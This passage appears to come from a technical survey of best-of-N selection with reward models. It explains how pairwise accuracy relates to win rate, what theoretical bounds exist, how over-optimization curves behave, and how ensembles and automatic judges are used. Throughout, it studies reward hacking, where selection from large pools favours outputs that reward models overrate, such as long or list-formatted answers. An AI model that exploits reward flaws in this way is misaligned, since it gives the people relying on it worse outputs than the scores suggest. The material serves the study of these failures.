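The win rate is highest at N = 4. From N = 13 onwards, the model does worse than random choice, and with 64 candidates it nearly always returns one of the worst outputs the generator can write. A developer who knew only that the model was right on 90% of pairs could not predict this.

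Reward models with identical accuracy can differ just as much. All five in the next table are right on 75% of pairs.

| Reward model | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the best 29.3% correctly and scores the rest at random below them | 61% | 75% | 94% |
| Has normally distributed errors | 62% | 71% | 83% |
| Finds the correct quarter but reverses the order within it | 65% | 76% | 80% |
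| Ranks perfectly on half the prompts and guesses on the others | 58% | 65% | 72% |
| Ranks correctly but moves the worst 14.6% to the top | 54% | 48% | 17% |

The scores of the model in the top row carry no information about most outputs, yet with 16 candidates it is almost as good as a perfect model, because a pool of 16 nearly always contains an output from the part it ranks correctly. The model whose scores are random on half the prompts can never pass 75%, because extra candidates don't help on those prompts. The order of the models also changes with N, so a comparison at one pool size may not hold at another. The model that reverses each quarter is the best of the five with two candidates but third with 16.

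### Which errors affect the choice

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that covers all these cases. Let u be an output's percentile by score, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of the outputs at that percentile. The average quality of the selected candidate is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

If quality is measured as a percentile, V(N) is the win rate against a fresh draw. Selection weights each score percentile u by the factor N u^(N−1), which is the same for all percentiles when N = 1. When N = 64, about 96% of the weight is on the top 5% of scores, and almost half is on the top 1%.

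Pairwise accuracy gives no such extra weight to the highest-scoring outputs. The 1% of outputs with the highest scores appear in 2% of random pairs, so accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points if the reward model misordered all of those pairs. That drop is about the size of the margin of error of the overall score on *RewardBench 2*.

A selection test can miss the same flaw if its pools are too small. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models have the same curve Q(u) except in the top fraction δ of scores, their results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N on a quality scale from 0 to 1. For the top 1%, this limit is about 0.04 with four candidates and 0.47 with 64. A developer who tests with four candidates therefore learns little about how the reward model will behave with 64.

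The distribution of errors determines whether a very high score is good evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues treat the score as true quality plus an independent error, where quality has an upper limit. An extreme score can come from high quality and a moderate error, or from ordinary quality and a larger error. If errors are normally distributed, each further increase in the error is much less likely than the one before, so high quality is the better explanation and selection keeps improving with N. If extreme errors are more common, as in a Student t distribution, a huge error is only slightly less likely than a large one. The highest scores are then almost no evidence of quality, and as N grows the selected candidate becomes no better than a random output.

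Normally distributed errors can also harm selection when they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large N, the selected candidate has the quality level at which the errors vary most. If that level is below average, selection is worse than random choice. In one of their simulations with such errors, selection got worse at large N even though the scores ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

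Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for tasks with right and wrong answers. In their account, success depends on whether right answers outnumber wrong ones among the highest scores. If the scores of wrong answers vary enough, wrong answers can outnumber right ones there even though their average score is lower.

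For example, suppose that half of a generator's answers are right. Right answers score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model then scores the right answer higher in 81% of mixed pairs. But right and wrong answers are equally common among scores above 4, and wrong answers are more than four times as common among scores above 5. A pool of four answers rarely contains a score above 5, while a pool of several hundred usually does.

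These examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Gui and colleagues examined real reward models on PPE's pools of 32 outputs and found that failures among the top scores were rare, and all were in code generation. When they tried to predict where limiting the number of candidates would help, accuracy did about as well as a statistic based only on the top scores. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide to ordinary reward models at moderate N. But pools of 32 are poorly suited to detecting flaws in the top 1% of scores, so the result is less reassuring for a system that samples hundreds of candidates.

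### What accuracy can guarantee

Sriraman and Block ask how bad the selection can be for a given pairwise error, e, which they define on two independent outputs from the generator. Reversing a pair counts as a full error, and a tie in only one of the two rankings counts as half. Without ties, e is one minus the accuracy.

Their argument begins with the reward model's own opinion. By its own scores, the selected candidate beats a fresh draw N/(N + 1) of the time. This figure is wrong only to the extent that the model misorders the selected candidate and the fresh draw. Selection favours some outputs, but it cannot make any output more than N times as likely as the generator does, because there are only N chances to draw it. A misordered pair therefore comes up at most N times as often as it would between two random outputs, and so

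true win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − N × e

With four candidates and an accuracy of 96%, the win rate must be at least 0.80 − 4 × 0.04, or 64%. But the guarantee weakens quickly as errors become more common. The bound ensures a win rate above 50% only if accuracy exceeds 92.5% with 4 candidates, 97.2% with 16 and 99.2% with 64. Athene-RM-70B was right on 69% of PPE's single-generator pairs, which is far too low for the bound to be useful, so a developer who relies on such a reward model is relying on its errors being harmless.

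The right-hand side is largest at N = 1/√e − 1, where it equals (1 − √e)². At 99% accuracy, the guarantee peaks at 81% with nine candidates and falls to 34% with 64.

The bound overstates a real danger. A reward model that ranks outputs correctly, except that it moves the worst 0.5% to the top, has a pairwise accuracy of 99%. Its win rate peaks at 87% with about 14 candidates and drops to 72% with 64.

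Sriraman and Block's main theorem compares selection with a target, an imagined better generator. The loss is the target's win rate minus that of best-of-N, and up to a constant factor it is at most

N × e × log(1/e) + excess(N / log(1/e))

Here excess(M) measures how far the target is out of reach with M samples. Each output has a ratio, which is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the generator. The excess is the average amount by which this ratio exceeds M over the generator's outputs, counting outputs with a ratio below M as zero. If the target produces only the generator's best 1% of outputs, in the same proportions, the ratio is 100 for those outputs and 0 for all others. Then excess(50) is 0.01 × (100 − 50), or 0.5, and excess(100) is 0. More candidates bring the target within reach but also give the reward model more chances to select an output it has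 scored incorrectly.

A matching lower bound shows that no other method that samples from the generator and looks at the scores can guarantee much more. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which a small set of outputs, with total probability at most e, is better than the scores indicate. The pairwise error stays below e because few pairs include these outputs. The target produces them often, but a selection method cannot identify them, so it falls short by at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M × e + excess(M). Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

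"Optimal" here means only that, in the worst case, no method using only the pairwise error and the distance to the target does much better. A method that also used information about where a particular reward model tends to fail could do better on that model. A developer also needs an estimate of e to choose N well, and can get one only from labelled pairs.

### Why the pairs must come from the same generator

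The factor N in the bound holds only when the labelled pairs come from the generator that writes the candidates. If they come from other generators, an output that is common among the candidates may be almost absent from the test. The reward model could then misjudge that output badly without noticeably lowering its measured accuracy.

Accuracy can differ greatly between sets of outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* trained reward models on different mixtures of pairs and treated the ranking by another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true one. One model was trained only on pairs from the generator in use, and another only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of outputs from other language models. The last two columns come from applying the formula for normal errors to each accuracy, with 16 candidates.

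| Training pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Win rate implied by UltraFeedback | Win rate implied by the generator's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the generator | 63.0% | 66.0% | 70% | 73% |
| From UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% | 85% | 63% |

A developer who used the UltraFeedback results would choose the second model and expect it to win by 15 points. But that model does worse than the first on the outputs it would actually have to choose between, by about ten points if errors are normally distributed. The difference between the two sets of outputs therefore matters more here than the difference between the reward models.

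### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Because too large a pool can do harm, Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N. It samples N outputs, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. With 64 candidates and M = 4, it picks at random from the top 16. The loss is then at most a constant times

excess(M) + M × e + 1/N

The reward model's error is now multiplied by M, which stays fixed, instead of by N. Adding candidates reduces the last term and does not change the others, so a larger pool no longer weakens the guarantee.

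Picking at random from the top quarter by score helps with the reward model that puts the worst 5% of outputs on top. In a very large pool, that quarter consists of the worst 5% of outputs and the best 20%. One pick in five is therefore bad, and the win rate is 0.2 × 0.025 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 72.5%. With the same model, the win rate of ordinary best-of-N peaks at no more than 66% and then falls sharply as the pool grows.

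M still has to be chosen to suit the reward model. With M = 20, the variant would pick only from the bad 5%, and its win rate would be 2.5%. The variant's caution also lowers its win rate when the scores are good. With a perfect reward model and a very large pool, the variant with M = 4 has a win rate of 87.5%, while ordinary best-of-N approaches 100%. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method where developers can tune N and do not need performance to hold up as the pool grows.

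### Expected reward instead of win rate

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judged best-of-N less favourably a year earlier. The two papers share Block as an author and differ mainly in what they measure. Huang and colleagues assume that every output has a true numerical reward, and they judge selection by the average true reward of the selected outputs. They measure the reward model's error as the root mean squared difference between its score and the true reward over the generator's outputs.

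Huang and colleagues divide the loss compared with a better target generator into two parts. One part shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain outputs as good as the target's. The other grows as √N times the reward model's error. With the best choice of N, the worst-case loss is proportional to the error raised to the power 2/3, and they prove that best-of-N cannot improve on this rate. The best possible method has a loss proportional to the error itself. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.001 would give a loss of about 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method, ignoring constants and logarithms.

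Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the better rate. It sets a score threshold and selects among the outputs above it, each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. An output with an extremely high score is more likely to be selected, but not certain to be. As with the top-fraction variant, a separate setting controls how cautious the selection is, so the guarantee does not weaken as the pool grows.

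Best-of-N is nearly optimal for average reward too if the target is at most a few times as likely as the generator to write any given output. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition when the generator is right reasonably often. For example, if the generator is right a quarter of the time, a target that writes only the generator's right answers makes each of them four times as likely.

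All the tasks in Huang and colleagues' main experiments were of this kind, and many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. On school arithmetic problems answered by Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N selection from 8,192 outputs with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the cautious method 12.4%. The cautious method helped most where the reward scores were unreliable, which fits the theory, but the experiments provide little evidence about open-ended writing, where quality comes in many degrees.

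The two verdicts on best-of-N are compatible because a win rate limits how much a single output can matter. Suppose that one output in a thousand is disastrous, with a true reward of −1,000 when all others lie between 0 and 1, and that the reward model ranks the disastrous outputs highest but orders the rest correctly. It then ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. With 16 candidates, it selects a disastrous output on 1.6% of prompts, which lowers the win rate by only about 1.5 points but brings the average reward down to roughly −15. Sriraman and Block prove that when rewards have no limit, even a tiny pairwise error allows an arbitrarily large loss in average reward. Conversely, they prove that Huang and colleagues' method in some cases loses many times more win rate than the top-fraction variant does.

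## How selection quality changes with the number of candidates

A best-of-N curve plots the true quality of the selected candidate, averaged over prompts, against N. At N = 1 there is only one candidate, so the curve starts at the generator's average quality. Random choice stays at that level for every N, while an oracle selector keeps improving or levels off as the pool grows. A useful reward model's curve lies between the two. A reward model's curve falls below the random line if it assigns the highest scores to bad outputs, as with the reward model that ranks the worst 5% on top.

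*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on how scores relate to quality, the curve of selection quality against the number of candidates has at most one turning point. The curve can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. A rise followed by a fall is the usual picture of over-optimization, and the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold. But as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, an imperfect reward model can produce any of the four shapes, so developers have to measure to find out which one they have.

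### Estimating the curve from one labelled pool

Nakano and colleagues found a way to measure how selection quality changes with the number of candidates, N, using only one pool of M labelled candidates per prompt. They average the quality of the highest-scoring candidate in every possible group of N drawn from the M. A simple formula gives this average without drawing the groups. This takes much less sampling and labelling than the obvious method, which is to sample many new pools of every size and label each selected candidate.

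Sort the M candidates by score, from low to high. Candidate i is the selection in a group if the group contains it and the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. There are C(i − 1, N − 1) such groups out of C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is therefore

quality at N = sum over i of [C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)] × quality of candidate i

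For M = 4 and N = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The table shows these weights applied to the four answers about candle wax, using the human grades from 0 to 3.

| Candidate, from lowest score to highest | Grade | Weight, N = 1 | Weight, N = 2 | Weight, N = 3 | Weight, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (soak in cold water) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ("Try washing it.") | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
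| 3 (good advice after candle-making) | 3 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 (good advice alone) | 2 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Average grade of the selection** | | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| **Average grade with an oracle** | | 1.50 | 2.33 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

The curve peaks at N = 3 and then falls, because the reward model ranks the second-best answer first and a larger group is more likely to contain that answer. The oracle row comes from the same formula, with the candidates sorted by grade instead of score. Candidates with the same score each get the average quality of their tied group. For the proofs that Ma and colleagues graded, this formula would have made averaging over random subsets unnecessary.

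The estimate is unbiased for every N up to M, but its precision varies with N. It uses all the labels at N = 1 but only one candidate per prompt at N = M. With 500 prompts and a selection that is right half the time, the margin of error at N = M is about ±4.4 percentage points. Neighbouring points share most of their data, so the curve looks smooth even when it is imprecise.

Noise can make a curve appear to peak when it does not. The highest of many noisy points is partly due to luck, so the drop from that point to the end of the curve tends to look too large. Gui and colleagues use confidence intervals that account for choosing the peak after seeing the data, and they accept a decline only if its interval excludes zero.

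Labelling whole pools is expensive, so Nakano and colleagues avoided most of the cost by rating the selected outputs with a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data. Its ratings predicted human preferences well for pools of up to 64 candidates. The researchers expected the ratings to become too favourable with larger pools, because selection would eventually favour outputs that both reward models overrate.

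### Three summaries of a curve

In PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, four generators produced the pools of 32 answers to prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. The researchers dropped every prompt on which all 32 answers were right or all were wrong, and most of those on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. The oracle curve on PPE therefore reaches 100% at N = 32, which it would not do on unfiltered prompts.

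They summarise each curve in three numbers:

- the highest average quality at any N from 1 to 32
- the average quality at N = 32, which they call the end score
- the squared difference in quality between the selected answer and the best one in the pool, averaged over all N from 1 to 32

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so the squared difference is 1 when the reward model picks a wrong answer even though a right one was available, and 0 otherwise. The third number is therefore the average gap between the reward model's curve and the oracle's.

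Three invented reward models show what the first two summaries leave out.

| | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | Highest point | End score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 52% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 64% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Model C | 40% | 64% | 45% | 64% | 45% |

A and B have the same end score, although B is 12 points better with eight candidates. B and C have the same highest point, although C is a poor choice for anyone who samples 32. The highest point is also inflated by chance, because it is the largest of 32 noisy estimates. The average distance to the oracle uses the whole curve but weights every N equally, so half the weight falls on pools of 17 or more. A developer who plans to sample four candidates would learn more from the single point at N = 4.

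### Declines on a coding benchmark

Frick and colleagues found that many reward models selected worse programs at large N on MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Gui and colleagues found rare failures among top scores on PPE's pools, all of them on these problems. For six of 13 reward models, the programs with the top eighth of scores were right less often than average.

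| Reward model on MBPP Plus | Pairwise accuracy | N at the peak | Fall from the peak to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-RM-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

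Four of the six reward models selected worse than random at every N above 1, so selection quality fell steadily instead of following the familiar rise and fall. All six ranked right and wrong programs about as well as a coin toss or worse, so these are not cases of a good reward model failing at the extremes. A plain accuracy test on the same problems would have given enough warning. The results for Skywork and the smallest InternLM2 model are also statistically weak.

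The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more often had a written description of the function and explanatory text around the code. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only associations, but they fit the earlier finding that length and formatting can raise a score without improving correctness.

The generator mattered as much as the reward model. When Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, the eighth that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average, and its curve fell by only 1.1 points. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top eighth were correct about 13 points less often than average, and the curve fell by 17.8 points. The other five reward models also did well with some generators and badly with others. A curve averaged over the four generators may therefore differ from the curve for each of them.

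### Over-optimization against a "gold" reward model

Human labels for pools of hundreds or thousands of outputs would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, with the higher-scoring output in each pair marked as preferred. The researchers used 90% of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller models then selected outputs, and the researchers treated the gold model's scores for those outputs as the truth.

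Instead of N itself, they measured how far selection moves the output away from what the generator would normally write. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions:

distance = log N − (N − 1)/N

Selecting the best of N outputs multiplies the probability of an output at score percentile u by N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, log N + (N − 1) log u, over the selected outputs. Since log u averages −1/N over those outputs, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This formula is exact only when no scores tie, and Beirami and colleagues proved that it is otherwise an upper bound.

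With d for the square root of this distance, the average gold score of the selected outputs closely followed

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table illustrates the curve with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score, with the generator's average at zero.

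| N | Distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, 16 candidates give 90% of the largest possible gain, and going past the peak to 1,000 reduces the gain only slightly. A developer with such a reward model would save a lot of computation by stopping early, with little loss of quality.

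The formula predicted new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit alone. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then ran an experiment with N up to 60,000. They could not find a formula that worked as well for the small reward models' own scores, which kept rising after the gold score had started to fall.

Larger reward models did better: β fell smoothly as they grew, so the curve bent down less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Weak evidence suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under selection, whether size or data produced that loss.

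Selection improved the outputs of a generator with 6 billion parameters less than those of one with 1.2 billion, because the larger generator's outputs were better to begin with. But quality peaked at a similar number of candidates for both. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

They also trained generators against the same reward models with reinforcement learning. Training had to move the generator much further in KL divergence than selection did to produce the same gain or decline. KL divergence can therefore be used to compare two values of N, but not to compare selection with training.

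Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by two kinds of error. Ordinary noise in the scores makes selection less effective, because some outputs win only by chance. They attribute the fall mostly to errors on outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better at every length in the training data, a reward model might also favor answers that are too long.

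Results for a single prompt are less smooth than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model choosing among ten candidates selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates, it selected an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it selected a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. The gold model's scores were therefore flawed too, so the experiment measures how much two reward models disagree, not how far selection departs from what people want.

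The real decline could be larger or smaller than the synthetic one. The gold model's labels are always consistent with one another, unlike those of human labellers. The gold model also has the same architecture as the reward models trained on its labels, and the researchers warn that reward models tend to be correlated. This experiment would not detect any errors that the gold model shares with the others.

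### Ensembles and shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied those common errors with human preference data. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then turned each of these models into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

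The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different outputs from the same pool of 16 more than half the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since a pool often contains several good outputs. But other reward models scored the selected outputs lower than the selecting model had, and the gap was much larger when the scoring and selecting models came from different pretraining runs.

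Reward models from the same pretraining run overrate one another's selections. A likely reason is that they start from the same internal representation of text. The preference data determine how they rank typical outputs but not how they score unusual ones, which depends on what each model learned in pretraining. A developer who checks a selection with a second reward model built on the same base model will probably overestimate its quality.

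Averaging the scores of several reward models can cancel errors that the models don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with single models. They used a larger T5 reward model to compare the selected outputs with unselected outputs from the same generator.

| Selector for summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
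| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the selectors, so these win rates may be too high. A second judge, the general-purpose language model PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' selections to those of single models on both summaries and dialogue. The advantage of separate pretraining runs was statistically clear only for summaries.

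Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for each prompt, which can matter when scores from several models are combined. The constants don't affect which candidate has the highest average, since each model adds the same amount to every candidate, but they can change which one has the highest median or minimum. The researchers therefore added a small penalty in training that pulled the scores for each pair towards a sum of zero.

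Ensembles reduced over-optimization but did not remove it, because all five members sometimes made the same mistake, which averaging cannot correct. The clearest examples came from reinforcement learning, which changes outputs much more than selecting among 64 candidates does. Every member favored lists, and when a dialogue model was trained against the ensemble or against most of the individual members, about half of its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.

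### Where recent curves peak

Studies from 2026 differ on how serious the decline is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found large declines with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and a reward model trained on the OpenAssistant data. They sampled up to 512 answers to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard).

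| Test | Reward model, highest accuracy | Reward model, N = 512 | Typicality only, highest accuracy | Typicality only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The last two columns come from their remedy. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on the generator's typical answers to arithmetic problems. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, so subtracting the error from the reward score makes selection more cautious. On GSM8K, the combined score reached 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. But selecting the most typical answer, without using the reward score, beat the reward model on all three tests and the combined score on two of them. These declines therefore show what happens with a reward model that contributes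 little on the task.

Gui and colleagues got much flatter curves. Their generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote 256 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.8.

| Reward model | MATH-500: N at the peak | Fall by N = 256 | GSM8K: N at the peak | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 1B | 24 | 0.5 points | 12 | 0.7 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3B | 160 | 0.1 points | 12 | 0.5 points |
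| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 256 | none | 24 | 0.3 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 64 | 0.5 points | 16 | 0.3 points |

None of these falls is distinguishable from zero, so the exact peaks mean little. Using more than one or two dozen candidates brought no measurable benefit on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 the best reward model's selections were still improving at 256 candidates.

Both studies tested the smallest Skywork reward model. Yu and colleagues found that its accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while Gui and colleagues found almost no fall. A plausible reason is that Yu and colleagues used a weaker generator, which writes more wrong answers that could receive a high score, but they also sampled twice as many candidates.

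Changing how the reward model receives its input can also produce a decline. When Gui and colleagues gave Tulu 3 only the answer, as if a user had written it, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64 and fell by 6 points by N = 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when they kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted, so the missing question was not the main cause. A developer who formats the input incorrectly could easily blame the reward model for the decline.

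In simulations with frequent extreme errors, Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between the reward model's scores and output quality from 0.5 to 0.95. This moved the peak in selection quality only from 12 to 32 candidates, though it shrank the decline after the peak by about 40%. The result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that selection quality declines less with better reward models. Even with a high correlation, however, selecting from a large pool can give worse outputs than selecting from a smaller one.

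*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same problem in models that control robots, where larger pools increasingly favour actions whose predicted scores are too high. With 75 candidates, choosing at random with higher probabilities for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly. No single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

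### What to report with a curve

A selection result should cover the number of candidates (N) the developer will use, some smaller values, and at least one larger value. The smaller values show whether the extra computation is worthwhile, and the larger one shows how close the system is to a decline in selection quality. Results should not be extrapolated beyond the size of the labelled pool, since a small pool can miss flaws among the highest-scoring outputs.

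Measuring the curve is also the practical way to find the well-chosen N that Sriraman and Block's guarantee requires. N needs to be chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another, since otherwise the same chance variation would affect both the choice and the result. Gui and colleagues set a limit on N using half of PPE's prompts and tested it on the other half. On the six failing coding curves, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Over all 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the average gain was 0.9 points.

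Results should be reported with the generator and its temperature. The same reward model can improve one generator's output and worsen another's, and changing the temperature changes the candidates even when the generator stays the same. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the share of right answers from 40% to 36%, but raises the share of 16-candidate pools with at least one right answer from 70% to 80%. A reward model that achieves a third of the possible gain at both temperatures would then improve on random choice by about 15 points instead of 10, even though it is no better at selection.

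It helps to report the random and oracle results at each N, because the distance between them measures how much the quality of the candidates varies. The prompt filter should also be stated, since it can change that distance. PPE, for example, widens it by removing very easy and very hard prompts. It also helps to say who or what labelled the outputs, because an automatic judge can have biases that matter more at large N.

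## Automatic judges in place of human evaluators

Most published win rates for selected candidates now come from a language model or a second reward model instead of people. Automatic judges make large tests affordable, but they have their own biases, and a reward model that shares those biases can look better than it is.

### A second reward model as judge

In the simplest set-up, the judge scores each candidate the tested reward model selects, and the researchers report the average score. Gao and colleagues' "gold" model worked this way. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *When Distance Distracts* to test a change to Bradley-Terry training. They show that how much training corrects a misordered pair depends partly on how differently the network represents the two outputs. If two programs differ by one fatal error, the network represents them in nearly the same way, so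 the correction is weak. Their method, NormBT, gives such pairs more weight.

Reward models were trained on 80,000 pairs drawn at random from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They selected from up to 402 outputs for each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and a judge model with 7 billion parameters scored the selections. Outputs selected by reward models trained with NormBT scored higher on average than those selected by models trained with the ordinary method or three variants of it.

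An average gold score has no natural unit, so developers can use it to rank selectors but not to estimate how often people would notice the difference. The judge in this study was also trained on all of Unified-Feedback, including the pairs used to train the tested models. If the labels in that collection favour long answers, the judge and the tested models probably learned to favour them too.

A judge's scores also give a win rate if the judge scores a baseline output. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 and a larger reward model as evaluators on 500 prompts, with pools of 2 to 256 outputs. All their reward models won more than half of the comparisons. With the smaller of two generators, the win rate peaked at 64 outputs for the smallest reward model and at eight for the largest, then levelled off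 or fell slightly. The margin of error with 500 prompts is about four points, so the slight falls are weak evidence of a real decline. The judging reward model agreed with 72% of held-out human comparisons and the largest model it judged agreed with 68%, so the judge was only a little more accurate.

The main advantage of automatic judges is that their scores can be reused. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* used two reward models as judges, each of which scored 8,000 candidates once. Those 16,000 scores were enough to evaluate 900 reward models, covering six ways of choosing pairs to label, three labelling budgets and 50 repetitions of each combination. Human evaluators would need over 1,300 hours to grade the same candidates at ten minutes each, the time Nakano and colleagues' evaluators needed for a comparison.

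### A language model as judge

A language model judge usually compares two answers directly, using a prompt like MT-Bench's. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a version in which the judge must end its justification with a fixed label for the winner. A program looks for this label and records the verdict as missing if there is none. The win rate is the share of the remaining verdicts that favour the selected candidate.

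AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers written by GPT-4 Turbo (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A near tie therefore counts as roughly half a win.

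*RainbowPO* (2024), a study of training methods, calls AlpacaEval fast, cheap and replicable, and notes that its developers validated it against 20,000 human annotations. Replicability matters because a developer can test a new reward model next year with the same judge and prompt, whereas a new group of human evaluators may apply different standards. If the judge is a commercial language model, this works only while the provider keeps the same version available.

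Automatic judges can also provide enough comparisons for a narrow confidence interval. With 10,000 prompts, the margin of error is about one percentage point. Even the roughly 1,470 prompts per reward model in the earlier sample-size example would be a large project for human evaluators, but they are routine for a language model. However, a larger sample reduces only random error and doesn't correct for a preference that the judge applies to every prompt.

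### How a shared bias raises the win rate

Suppose that people care only about quality, that length and quality are unrelated among a generator's outputs, and that the judge values the two equally. Reward model A's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and 0.5 with length. Reward model B's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality and none with length. If everything is normally distributed, the earlier formula gives these win rates against a fresh draw with 16 candidates:

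| Reward model | Win rate according to people | Win rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A (rewards quality and length) | 74% | 83% |
| B (rewards quality only) | 79% | 71% |

People would prefer B's selections, but the judge puts A ahead by 12 points. A selects answers that are long as well as good, and the judge favors both qualities. The gap between the judge's and people's win rates for A also grows with the size of the pool. With four candidates, people would give A a win rate of 65% and the judge would give it 71%, a difference of six points instead of nine.

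### Quality and length measured separately

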